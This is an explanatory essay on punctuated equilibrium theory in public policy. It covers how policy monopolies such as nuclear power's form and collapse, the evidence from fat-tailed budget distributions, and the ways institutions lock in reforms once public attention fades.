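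Sugar growers lost their protection and then regained it. Congress abolished the quotas in 1974, after the world price had soared and the programme no longer seemed worth keeping. Growers soon had price supports again, according to Time's *Going Sour on Sugar Payoffs*, and President Reagan restored import quotas in 1982. By the mid-1990s, the programme had many organised critics, and the Future of Freedom Foundation reports that 223 members of the House, a majority, had sponsored a bill to end it. The sugar lobby persuaded several of them to switch sides, and in 1996 the House voted 217 to 208 to keep the programme.

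## How does public attention bring down a policy monopoly?

Congressman Cooley's committee kept control of sugar policy through years of bad publicity because the rest of Congress still left the subject to it. The group that ran American civilian nuclear power looked even more secure in 1960, but by the end of 1977 Congress had abolished both the agency and the committee at its centre. Baumgartner and Jones used nuclear power as a leading case for their theory of how policy monopolies collapse, which they set out in a 1991 journal article and in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993, second edition 2010).

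### An institution and an idea

A policy monopoly needs both institutions that limit who can take part and an idea that ties the policy to something no politician can safely oppose, such as progress, patriotism or economic growth. Baumgartner and Jones thought earlier writers on iron triangles had described the institutions well but neglected this idea, the policy image. A good policy image leaves outsiders supportive or indifferent, so they stay away. Experts inside the monopoly encourage this by calling the questions too technical for anyone else, as bankers do with lending, doctors with treatment and generals with defence.

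A monopoly also absorbs complaints. Someone with a grievance usually has to take it to the officials who made the policy, and they can end the matter with a small concession. Baumgartner and Jones call this negative feedback and compare it to a thermostat, which turns up the heat when a room cools and so keeps the temperature steady.

A policy monopoly is in danger when somebody gives outsiders a reason to care. Most policies have several aspects, but Baumgartner and Jones found that public attention tends to settle on one at a time. A nuclear reactor, for example, produces electricity and also warms the river that cools it. While people think of it as a source of electricity, a committee on fisheries has no reason to discuss it. Once they think about the river, the committee can claim that part of the subject, and critics can win without persuading anyone in the original policy community.

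Each new participant then makes it more likely that another will join, a process called positive feedback. Baumgartner and colleagues describe this pattern in crime policy in the 1960s. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The researchers could not say which of the three increases came first, since each reinforced the others.

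The people who run a policy monopoly fight back, often with more money and better connections than their critics. But their skill at private negotiation may be useless in a public argument. The challengers may also be powerful, as when one large industry opposes another.

### How enthusiasm built the nuclear monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of atomic science and weapons. Congress gave all bills on the subject to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members came from both the House and the Senate. Opponents of an ordinary bill can try to stop it in a House committee and again in a Senate one, but those who opposed an atomic bill had only this committee to approach, and it was friendly to the industry. Its members also saw secret information that the rest of Congress did not.

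Power Magazine reports that the Joint Committee could review and nullify actions proposed by the AEC, the White House or the military. The AEC soon learned to use the committee as protection against the White House, particularly over its budget.

At first the monopoly dealt mainly with weapons. In 1953, President Eisenhower launched "Atoms for Peace", a campaign for civilian uses of atomic energy. A year later, the AEC's chairman predicted that electricity would become "too cheap to meter". The Joint Committee drafted a bill to create a private atomic-power industry (Time, *What It Proposes*). The law that followed required the AEC to promote the new industry, regulate its safety and continue developing weapons. The AEC gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion, according to a history hosted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the safety work.

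Nobody in the policy community wanted to slow the growth of nuclear power. In the late 1950s, John McCone, the new AEC chairman, promised the committee a more vigorous power programme. Time reported that when he added that the existing one had been good, Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee snapped at him. The committee oversaw the AEC, and its members were complaining that the agency had built too little.

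In the 1950s, nuclear power had few organised opponents. Politicians and reporters paid it a great deal of favourable attention, and Congress created institutions to promote it that remained when the excitement faded. Baumgartner and Jones call this kind of surge a wave of enthusiasm. It differs from what many political scientists had assumed, which was that when one group mobilises, its opponents do too, and the result is a rough balance.

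Pesticides had a similar start. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), Baumgartner and Jones's proposal for their book, describes how the Department of Agriculture convinced others in 1957 that it could eradicate the fire ant. Government aircraft then sprayed nearly the entire South. Two decades later, the public associated pesticides with cancer and toxic waste.

In a wave of criticism, attention rises again but is hostile, and the newcomers want to restrain the industry. Publicity can therefore build or break a monopoly, depending on what people think of the subject when they start paying attention. If a campaigner draws more attention to a technology people admire, the publicity may only help it get a subsidy.

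### Dissent, lawsuits and new committees

Some of the most damaging critics of the AEC came from its own field. From 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at an AEC-funded laboratory, argued that its radiation limits were far too lax. They calculated that if the whole population received the permitted dose, many thousands more people would die of cancer each year. The AEC disputed this, but in 1971 it proposed much stricter limits on what power plants could release, as *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* recounts. Telling worried neighbours to trust the scientists was less convincing once the scientists were arguing in public.

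Other people objected to the warm water the plants discharged into rivers and bays. The AEC said it had no authority over heat, which gave fishermen and state officials a good reason to take the complaint elsewhere. Minnesota went further and set limits on radioactive releases from one plant that were far stricter than the AEC's. In 1971, a federal court ruled that federal law preempted the state's limits, but the AEC proposed tightening its own rules that same year.

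Critics could also challenge the AEC through its licensing procedure. In the spring of 1971, Daniel Ford, who was teaching himself about reactors, found an AEC notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of official announcements. It gave public groups thirty days to request a hearing on the licence for the Pilgrim plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts. No newspaper had mentioned the notice. Ford wrote to the Boston papers, but according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, the only result was a brief article in the Boston Globe.

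He pursued the hearing anyway and worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They questioned whether the emergency cooling systems would work if a reactor lost its normal cooling water. Other groups were raising the same question elsewhere, and in January 1972 the AEC opened national hearings that ran into 1973. Under cross-examination, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories admitted they had doubts about the systems.

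A federal appeals court in Washington forced a larger change in July 1971. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland had sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to weigh those effects for itself before it licensed a plant. The act gave judges a reason to examine the AEC's work, even though Congress had not written it with reactors in mind.

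### What the press and Congress were doing

Baumgartner and Jones measured the change in image by classifying the titles of magazine articles listed in the Readers' Guide, an index of popular periodicals. They asked, roughly, whether someone in the industry would be glad to see each title. Favourable titles dominated in the 1950s, and hostile ones overtook them around the end of the 1960s. Titles are a crude guide to what articles say, and magazine editors' views may differ from the public's. But applying the same method to several decades of articles can at least help date a change that participants might remember differently.

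Baumgartner and Jones counted congressional hearings on nuclear power and judged whether each was favourable or critical. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had once held nearly all of them, mostly to promote the technology. From the late 1960s, other committees began to hold hearings on safety, waste and the environment. Much of the shift towards criticism came from these committees, and much less from Joint Committee members changing their minds.

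By 1974, members of Congress outside the Joint Committee were openly dissatisfied. In July, Senator Stuart Symington introduced a bill to make sure the Senate received the nuclear information it needed for its decisions. According to a memorandum in the Ford Library, many members of Congress felt inadequately informed. The Joint Committee voted unanimously to report its own version of the bill, which suggests that it could no longer ignore the dissatisfied members.

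In October 1974, Congress passed a law abolishing the Atomic Energy Commission. Two new agencies took over its work in January 1975. One handled research and promotion, and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, handled safety. In 1977 the House took away the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's power over legislation. Congress abolished the committee later that year, and several ordinary committees divided up its work.

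### What was left for Three Mile Island to change

American nuclear power was already declining before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, although many people date the decline from the day it began, 28 March 1979, when a reactor lost cooling water and part of its core melted. By then, the institutions that had protected the industry were gone, and so was the demand for reactors. American utilities ordered about forty in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, and they later cancelled every one ordered after 1973. The accident led regulators to suspend licensing for a time and demand expensive changes to existing plants, so it probably deepened the decline and made a recovery harder.

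Ordinary voters had not turned against nuclear power before the accident either. In June 1976, Californians voted by about two to one against a proposition that would have severely restricted nuclear plants. Voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November. But the critics had already won in California's 120-member legislature. Just before the June vote, it passed laws that barred new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste.

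The audience that broke the nuclear power monopoly consisted mostly of scientists, lawyers, state officials, activists and members of other committees, which matters for Schattschneider's argument. Williams, in *Anti-Nuclear Protest in America*, separates activist groups that worked through the usual political channels from those that used non-violent direct action at the plants. At Seabrook in New Hampshire, police arrested more than 1,400 protesters in 1977. None of these people could outvote the supporters of nuclear power across a whole state, but they could file lawsuits, hold hearings or draw attention to a building site.

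### Does tobacco fit?

Smoking also lost a favourable image. Baumgartner and Jones contrast the 1950s, when smoking seemed glamorous, with the 1980s, when many Americans thought it unhealthy and dirty. But scholars disagree about whether policy changed as sharply as the image did.

Shockley (2017), in *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*, summarises the dispute over the 1998 settlement between the tobacco companies and 46 state attorneys general. Givel examined policy in all fifty states from 1990 to 2003 and concluded that the settlement only looked like a major change, because policy still mostly favoured the industry. Wood replied that it brought lasting new rules on how companies could make, sell and advertise tobacco. Worsham studied the period from 1945 to 2004 and found that the old monopoly had been under strain since 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported on the dangers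 of smoking. As more venues became involved, discussion shifted from promoting tobacco to the harm it does to health.

They may all be right about the years and policies they studied. This is awkward for the theory because Baumgartner and Jones give no fixed rule for how large or fast a change must be to count as the collapse of a monopoly. A defender of the theory can therefore often find a longer period in which the pattern appears.

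### Costs and falling demand

Economics could explain the decline of nuclear power with little reference to politics. Between 1972 and 1982, reactors became much more expensive to build while demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. A reactor takes years to build and earns nothing until it runs, so a utility that no longer needs the power has good reason to cancel the project.

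The timing supports this explanation. Magazine articles with hostile titles began to outnumber those with favourable ones several years before orders for reactors peaked in 1973. If bad publicity had frightened the utilities directly, they should have stopped ordering sooner. Instead, they stopped after the oil embargo that began in October 1973, which raised energy prices and led people to use less electricity.

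Politics may still have caused part of the rise in costs. Linda Cohen, Mathew McCubbins and Frances Rosenbluth (1995) compared the United States with Japan, where construction boomed while American orders collapsed. According to Wikisum, they criticised economists for blaming high American costs without asking why the costs were higher. They attributed the difference to the United States having more veto players, people or institutions able to block a decision. *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak* (1983), a study of people in industry, finance and government, also connects declining public support with tougher oversight and more hearings.

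A lawsuit can make a project more expensive by delaying it, even if the lawsuit fails. For example, a utility that had borrowed $1 billion at 10 per cent interest to build a plant would owe at least $200 million more in interest if a lawsuit delayed the opening by two years.

Around 2000, France got more than 75 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power and had cancelled only two plants. The theory would predict this, since French opponents had fewer places to appeal. But the comparison isn't decisive, because France also had little oil or coal of its own, and a single state-owned utility kept costs down by building many reactors to the same few designs.

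Costs and demand therefore explain the timing of the fall in orders better than the change in image does. They explain less about the changes in Washington, because slower growth in electricity use gave Congress no obvious reason to separate safety regulation from promotion or to divide one committee's work among several others. Energy shortages did contribute to those changes, since President Nixon wanted a new agency for energy research, and so did the retirement of several of the Joint Committee's most senior members by 1977.

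### Where are the people who made it happen?

Shockley objects that the theory describes how policies change without explaining why. Baumgartner and Jones took the name "punctuated equilibrium" from the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge, who had argued that most species appear quickly, in geological terms, and then change little until they die out. Gould and Eldredge claimed to describe a pattern in the fossil record and offered no new cause of evolution. In Shockley's view, Baumgartner and Jones do much the same for policy. We may be able to tell from bandwagons and shifts of attention that a large change is likely, but not which policy a government will adopt.

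Shockley is particularly concerned with policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time and resources in changing how others understand an issue. Baumgartner and Jones mention them often, but Shockley thinks these entrepreneurs explain little in the theory. He would treat them as the cause of change, as the economist Joseph Schumpeter did with business entrepreneurs, who upset settled markets by introducing new products and methods.

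Ford's discovery of the Pilgrim notice seems to support Shockley, because the thirty days might have passed without a challenge if Ford had not been reading about reactors that spring. But determined opponents had already failed to stop an earlier reactor. In 1956 the AEC approved construction of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, despite doubts among its own safety advisers, and trade unions led by the United Auto Workers went to court. They won on appeal in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision the following year.

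The unions had more money and members than Ford, and they also had experts on their side. But they fought during the wave of enthusiasm, when no environmental law gave judges another reason to intervene. Entrepreneurs can help explain who brings a challenge and in what form. To explain why a challenge succeeds in one decade and fails in another, we also need to know what venues were available and how people saw the issue.

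### Accidents and attention that change little

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws attention to a policy problem. Baumgartner and colleagues accept that a large shock can start major change, but think a long series of small ones can too. They compare this to sand falling grain by grain onto a pile until one more grain causes a landslide. On this view, the conditions that have already built up matter more than the event that finally sets off the change.

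Still, some events come from outside the policy area. A study of British nuclear power, *Nuclear Energy* (2006), found some support for the idea that images and venues interact, but found the theory weak on external events, international influences and cultural values. In 1989, for example, the British government withdrew its nuclear stations from the sale of the electricity industry after preparations for the sale revealed how much they would cost. Critics of nuclear power had complained about costs for years, but privatisation made investors examine the accounts. Baumgartner and Jones could call the investors a new audience, although no one had recruited them to the dispute over reactors.

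More attention may also slow a decision. In *Putting on the Brakes or Pressing on the Gas?* (2012), Michelle Wolfe found that press attention tended to slow the passage of bills through Congress. Coverage can alert opponents and bring new objections into the debate. Reporters may also prefer to cover controversial bills, which would take longer anyway. Either way, her finding is a problem for anyone who expects publicity to produce quick legislation. It is less of a problem for Baumgartner and Jones, who never claimed that each bill would move faster.

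Winning attention does not always change policy. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) began their research on social movements in Congress suspecting that movements are better at getting their issues discussed than at getting the laws they want.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) shows that the effect of public attention depends heavily on who is ready to use it. He compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Hurricanes brought plenty of news coverage and requests for relief, but few demands for a new policy, partly because no organised group was ready to propose one. After earthquakes, a community of scientists and engineers could propose safer building rules. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills. Competing bills already existed, and Congress passed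 a new law in August 1990.

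## Does policy in general change in long calms and short bursts?

Something dramatic happened in nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, so these cases can't show how policy usually changes. To find out, Jones and Baumgartner looked at yearly changes in spending across the whole federal budget and counted how many were small, moderate or large.

### What steady adjustment would look like

From the late 1950s, the standard view of budgeting was incrementalism, the idea that officials start from last year's figure and adjust it a little. Jones and Baumgartner work out the implications in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, where this year's policy equals last year's plus an adjustment. Suppose the adjustment is the sum of many separate pressures, such as prices, the weather and events abroad. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent influences of roughly similar weight tends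 to follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, however each one is distributed. There would then be many small changes, a fair number of moderate ones and almost no huge ones.

Steady growth would not change the shape of this curve. The typical American programme has grown by about 4 per cent a year since 1947, which only moves the middle of the curve from zero to 4 per cent.

Jones and Baumgartner tested this in a computer simulation with five random variables, none of which followed a bell curve. When they added the variables with equal weights, the totals followed a bell curve. They then gave one variable 80 per cent of the weight and the others 5 per cent each, and the totals had a taller peak and fatter tails, meaning more extreme values than in a bell curve. Kurtosis, a common measure of this shape, is 3 for a bell curve. It was 2.94 with equal weights and 5.65 with unequal weights.

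The second run represents a government with limited attention that watches one indicator closely and neglects the rest. Jones and Baumgartner call this disproportionate information processing. Officials respond too little to most information and then too much to whatever they can no longer ignore. For example, American policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but treated it as irrelevant until the news media published photographs of the abuse.

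### Rules that hold policy back

Even officials who notice a problem may be unable to act on it because of institutional friction, the resistance to change that decision rules create. One such rule is that both houses of Congress and the president must agree on a law.

*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) illustrates friction with Social Security, the federal pension programme. After major amendments in 1939, Congress made only two very minor changes in the next decade. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both urged reform, advisory commissions supported it, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. In August 1950, Truman signed a law that raised old-age benefits by 77 per cent and covered many more people. Spending after inflation, which had grown by 3 per cent the year before, grew by 25 per cent in the next fiscal year and 37 per cent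 in the one after.

Friction can turn mild pressure into large jumps in policy. In an invented example, pressure for change builds up each year, and policy moves only when the total reaches 5. It then moves by the full total, and the count starts again from zero.

| Year | New pressure | Accumulated pressure | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
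| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The new pressure never exceeds 2 in any year, yet policy stays still for eight years and jumps by 6 in the other two. The first jump comes in year 5, although the new pressure that year is no greater than in years 2 and 8, when policy doesn't move. Anyone who looked only at the events of year 5 would miss most of the jump's cause, which lies in earlier years.

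Jones and Baumgartner ran a more realistic version for a million periods. Their simulated government responded partly to weak pressure and carried the rest forward. Pressure could also be negative, so a problem sometimes went away before anyone dealt with it. With a high threshold, a bell curve of pressures produced policy changes with a kurtosis of about 371. But the distribution of real budget changes had an even taller peak and fatter tails than the simulated one. Jones and Baumgartner attributed the difference to factors they had left out, including limited attention and bandwagons.

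### The federal budget

The original budget study measured how much some 60 spending categories changed each year, after inflation, from fiscal 1947 onwards. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?* (Epp and Baumgartner, 2014) extended it to 2012, with 66 categories and 3,831 yearly changes. Most of the changes were tiny, a surprising number were enormous, and far fewer were moderate than in a bell curve.

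Researchers usually summarise this shape with L-kurtosis, which is much less sensitive to a few extreme values than ordinary kurtosis. They calculate it from every possible set of four yearly changes. For each set, they take the gap between the largest and smallest changes and subtract three times the gap between the middle two. They then halve the average of these results and divide it by the average gap between two changes drawn at random. L-kurtosis is about 0.123 for a normal distribution and can't exceed 1. For the federal budget, it was 0.621.

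This pattern might still come from mixing different kinds of programme. Programmes with spending set by formula, such as pensions, could produce the tall peak, while spending on hurricanes and wars could produce the tails. To test this, Epp and Baumgartner removed the nine categories with the most short-lived jumps, and L-kurtosis fell only to 0.560. When they removed the formula-driven programmes instead, it rose slightly, to 0.632. The general shape therefore does not depend on either group, at least for American federal spending.

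Many of the jumps are at least half reversed within four years. Epp and Baumgartner ranked all the yearly changes from the biggest cut to the biggest increase, and counted the top and bottom tenths as punctuations, the theory's word for bursts. They could follow 726 of these for four years, and by then 279 of them, or 38 per cent, were at least half undone. Disaster relief had 37 punctuations, more than any other category, because Congress pays for a catastrophe and then stops. Spending on space flight rose sharply during the Apollo moon programme and later fell, but never returned to its old level. The collapse of a policy monopoly should look more like space flight than disaster relief, but both are counted in the same way in the distribution.

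Budgets also measure only money, so they can miss large changes in policy. For example, Congress split the promotion of nuclear power from its safety regulation in 1974, a large change that could have left total spending the same.

### Do costlier decisions produce bigger jumps?

If friction causes the bursts, they should be more extreme where decisions are harder to make. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen tested this on 15 data sets with more than 300,000 observations. They ranked institutions by how hard it is to reach a decision, from stock markets, where a buyer needs nobody's permission, to budgets. The table gives some of their results in that order. These are ordinary kurtosis values, so the benchmark is 3, not 0.123.

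| What the researchers measured | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Daily changes in the Dow Jones share index | 7.63 |
| Swings in House elections | 3.67 |
| New York Times stories, by topic | 10.18 |
| House hearings, by topic | 29.28 |
| Executive orders, by topic | 9.75 |
| Laws passed, by topic | 23.81 |
| Congressional budget authority | 85.29 |

Average kurtosis broadly followed the predicted pattern, rising from about 6 for markets, elections and news to 23 for hearings, executive orders and laws, and 72 for budgets. But executive orders scored far lower than predicted, and laws scored below hearings even though a hearing is much easier to arrange. Jones and colleagues then fitted curves directly to the tails of the distributions, a method they trusted more. This produced the order they had predicted, with laws highest, then executive orders, then hearings.

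The ranking was their own judgement, and they accepted that parts of it were debatable. They also counted laws without measuring their content. Two minor laws on a topic count for more than one landmark law, so the figures for laws are a better measure of how Congress moves between subjects than of how far it changes policy on each one.

Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compared several institutions within each of the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In all three countries, kurtosis rose as an issue moved from public discussion towards a final decision. Exposure to more turbulent events cannot explain the differences between institutions in one country, because they all deal with the same wars and recessions. The countries were more alike than different, although the framers of the American Constitution meant to slow decisions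 down and parliamentary systems are supposed to respond to voters more readily.

Other researchers have found fat tails in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts. This is good evidence for a general pattern, but it makes the pattern less useful for identifying closed policy communities. Fat tails also occur where no iron triangle is in control, as in the share prices that make up the Dow Jones index.

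### Disputes over the measure

Some researchers doubt that L-kurtosis captures what the theory is about. Workman and Thomas (2024), in *Measure Thrice, Punctuate Once*, describe two alternatives. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues argued in 2019 that calm and bursts are separate features, and that L-kurtosis underestimates the calm. They would fit a t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails get fatter as a number called its degrees of freedom gets lower. In 2022, Kaplaner and Steinebach proposed using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, to measure how unequally change is spread over the years.

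Workman and Thomas applied all three measures to 18,834 yearly spending changes in West Virginia's 55 counties. L-kurtosis and the Gini coefficient largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.848, and the typical county's rank differed by only three or four places between the two. The t-distribution ranked the counties very differently. The typical county moved 14 or 15 places, close to the average of about 18 expected between two random orderings.

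Workman and Thomas do not say which measure is right, and they note that a t-distribution is hard to fit to data as extreme as theirs. One county's capital spending had risen by 1.4 million per cent in a year, and they left that figure out when calculating L-kurtosis. The dispute does little to weaken the finding that budgets depart from a bell curve. It matters more for claims that one government is more prone to bursts than another, because those may depend on the measure.

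### Other ways to get fat tails

Jones and Baumgartner argued in 2005 that outside events alone could not explain the pattern, because so many independent events would average out to a bell curve. Baumgartner and Epp (2013), in *Explaining Punctuations*, weakened that argument by measuring some of the outside pressures directly. Tax revenue had fat tails in all fifty states, with L-kurtosis from 0.407 in South Carolina to 0.983 in Connecticut, and states with more erratic revenue tended to have more erratic spending. Public opinion also moved in bursts. They concluded that even a government with no friction and perfect attention would sometimes produce bursts if it responded to revenue or opinion.

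Bandwagons are another possible cause. If legislators or investors copy one another, a small change can become a large one even if no pressure had built up beforehand. Jones and colleagues acknowledged that bandwagons and friction produce distributions with similar tails and they could not separate the two.

Poor information and weak organisation may also contribute to punctuations. Epp and Baumgartner found that each additional agency involved in a budget category raised the odds of a punctuation by 4 per cent. Categories had between one and 27 agencies, so the odds nearly triple across that range. They suggest that having more agencies leaves more room for disagreement about solutions, but it may also make it harder for agencies to share what they know. Their model explained very little of the overall variation.

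West Virginia's counties all have the same basic institutions, so differences in formal rules can't easily explain why some have more erratic budgets than others. Workman and Thomas found the most extreme jumps in poor counties, such as McDowell, and prosperous ones, such as Monongalia. Poor counties usually have little to spend but occasionally receive a grant, while prosperous ones may struggle to decide what to do with a sudden inflow of money. These explanations are plausible, but Workman and Thomas did not test them.

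They also found that the counties' budgets were about as erratic as the most extreme ones other researchers had found in authoritarian regimes. An autocrat usually needs fewer people's consent than an American president, so formal veto points can't be the whole explanation. Officials in such regimes may be afraid to report bad news, so the government may learn of a problem only when it has become a crisis.

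### What starts a particular burst?

These distributions don't show that outsiders caused any particular burst. The people who pressed for Social Security reform in the 1940s included two presidents and many members of Congress, who already belonged to the policy community. According to Epp and Baumgartner, a study of British lawmaking by Peter John and Shaun Bevan found that about half of the large changes came from procedural adjustments or happened with almost no public attention.

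Baumgartner and Epp looked for a link between American spending and front-page coverage in the New York Times from 1996 to 2006. Spending punctuations occurred in 23 per cent of cases with heavy coverage and 19 per cent of the rest. But only 26 cases had heavy coverage, and one fewer punctuation among them would have erased the difference.

They found a stronger link with public opinion. After a large shift in one measure of the public's policy mood, 34 per cent of the next budget changes were punctuations, compared with 17 per cent after ordinary shifts. This fits the idea that a wider audience matters, although the same event could have moved both opinion and spending. A change of president made no difference. Punctuations made up about 10 per cent of cases both in a new president's first budget and in later ones.

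The distributions can't be used to predict when a burst will come either. Jones and colleagues compare them to earthquake records, which geologists can use to estimate how often large earthquakes occur but not when the next one will strike. Campaigners have the same difficulty because nobody can look up how much pressure has accumulated. In year 4 of the invented example, no new pressure arrived and policy did not move, so a discouraged campaigner might have given up a year before the first jump.

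## What keeps a change in place once the public looks away?

A burst of attention may produce a new law, but the public soon turns to something else. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described this loss of interest as part of an issue-attention cycle with five stages:

1. Conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. A dramatic event, or a series of them, alarms the public, and people are confident that the government can solve the problem.
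3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, both in money and in things they would have to give up.
4. Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem and others get bored, while a newer issue reaches its own second stage.
5. The problem stays in the background and recaptures public interest only now and then.

A campaign starts to lose public attention in the third stage of Downs's cycle. Smog, for example, comes partly from cars, so voters who want clean air discover that they may have to drive less. Downs expected the cycle mainly with problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many or powerful people, and are not exciting in themselves.

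Downs did not make clear whether people notice the costs before or after the government acts. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, point out that the timing matters a lot. An agency that Congress has already created will not disappear just because voters lose interest, but if Congress is still debating, it may never create one.

Downs thought that new institutions almost always persist after attention fades. Baumgartner and Jones suggest that these institutions may be the most important result of getting an issue onto the agenda. Peters and Hogwood tested the idea on 2,071 changes to federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. In five policy areas, organisational activity averaged 66 per cent more after the busiest decade than before it. The comparison is rough because the records for defence and foreign affairs, which peaked in the 1940s, cover only seven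 years before the peak.

Many of the organisations did not last in their original form. In commerce, replacements of existing organisations made up 38 per cent of all changes in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s. Downs's own example of persistence was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Johnson's administration set up in 1964 to fight poverty. Congress replaced it too, in 1975, and abolished the replacement in 1981, but Head Start, the preschool programme the Office had launched, continued in another department.

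Public support can also outlast public attention. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* reports that Americans largely stopped naming pollution as one of the country's biggest problems after 1970, but their support for environmental protection held up. A politician who attacked an environmental law therefore risked opposition from people who had stopped thinking about the law but still approved of it.

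### Ways to lock in a change

Lock-in occurs when institutions and interests sustain a policy change after public attention has gone. The American environmental laws of the early 1970s show several ways to achieve this. Schroeder's *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment* lists four major laws that Congress passed between 1969 and 1973. Those on air and water pollution imposed significant costs on industry, so industry had good reason to try to weaken them later.

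A new agency employs people whose jobs depend on the policy. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opened in December 1970, hired staff to reduce pollution and kept them working on it after reporters had moved on. Baumgartner and Jones observe that EPA officials look at an issue differently from those at the Small Business Administration. They also warn that an agency with a narrow mandate neglects other parts of the problem, which gives later critics a reason to demand another reorganisation.

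A right to sue lets outsiders enforce a law themselves. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 allowed citizens to sue polluters, and to sue the EPA if it failed to do something the law required. A right to be consulted is weaker, since officials can listen to advice and ignore it. Deadlines make lawsuits against an agency easier to win, because a judge can easily see that the agency has missed a date but may struggle to say whether it is working hard enough. Congress can postpone a deadline, though, as it did in 1977 when it gave carmakers more time to cut exhaust emissions.

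Disclosure requirements can change behaviour even when they forbid nothing. *Political Controls* points out that under the National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind the Calvert Cliffs ruling on nuclear plants, an agency may predict that a project will have devastating effects and still go ahead with it. But the agency has to employ people who can study those effects, and opponents can quote the findings in Congress or in the newspapers.

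A programme with protected funding doesn't have to ask Congress for money every year. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve for this reason. Protected funding can also protect a closed policy community. In Downs's time, the law reserved motor-fuel taxes for roads. This suited drivers and the highway lobby but left none of that money for public transport.

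Companies may also defend a rule once they have invested because of it. Carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most 1975 models to meet exhaust standards, and the firms that made the converters then had a commercial interest in keeping the standards strict.

Finally, a president can appoint former outsiders to run an agency. In 1977, President Carter chose Joan Claybrook, a former lobbyist for the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, to run the federal car-safety agency. This is probably the weakest way to keep a change in place, because the next president can appoint someone else, as Reagan did in 1981.

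### Procedures that favour the winners

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), argue that legislators design an agency's procedures to protect the groups that won the original fight. Legislators cannot foresee every decision the agency will face, but they can decide who gets notice of a proposal, who may take part, what evidence officials must consider and who has the burden of proof. Political scientists call this deck-stacking, and it gives the winning groups an advantage in later disputes.

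Who bears the burden of proof can matter a great deal. A drug company must show American regulators that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, the EPA had to show that a chemical already on sale posed an unreasonable risk. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of it.

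McCubbins, Noll and colleagues (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, add that procedures bind the members of the winning coalition too, each of whom will be tempted to steer the agency toward their own preferences later. Suppose a rule can have any strictness from 0 to 10. The House wants 4, the Senate 6 and the president 8, and they agree on 6. If the agency later moves to 7.5, the president will prefer that and can veto a bill that restores 6. If it moves to 4.5, the House can refuse to pass such a bill. Leaving aside veto overrides, the agency can settle anywhere between 4 and 8 without all three agreeing to reverse it. They therefore have good reason to restrict the agency while they still agree.

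Designing an agency's procedures to favour a reform's intended beneficiaries does not always work. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998), Steven Balla examined a reform of how Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people, paid doctors. He found that the agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. The study covers only one reform, and Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways, but it suggests that an open comment procedure can help a reform's losers fight back.

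### How the car-safety agency changed its method

In November 1965, Nader, then a little-known lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed dangerous designs on carmakers, who preferred to blame drivers. A Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff was already holding hearings on road safety. General Motors had hired detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president apologised to the subcommittee for this, which gave reporters a story about a giant company snooping on its critic. More than 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year, according to *In battle against the highway disease* (2016). Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously, and President Johnson signed it that September.

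The act created the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Congress mainly wanted it to set standards that would force carmakers to develop safety technology they would not otherwise have pursued. Congress also gave the agency power over recalls of defective cars but expected little from it. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Mashaw and Harfst, 1990) describes how the agency instead retreated from standards and concentrated on recalls.

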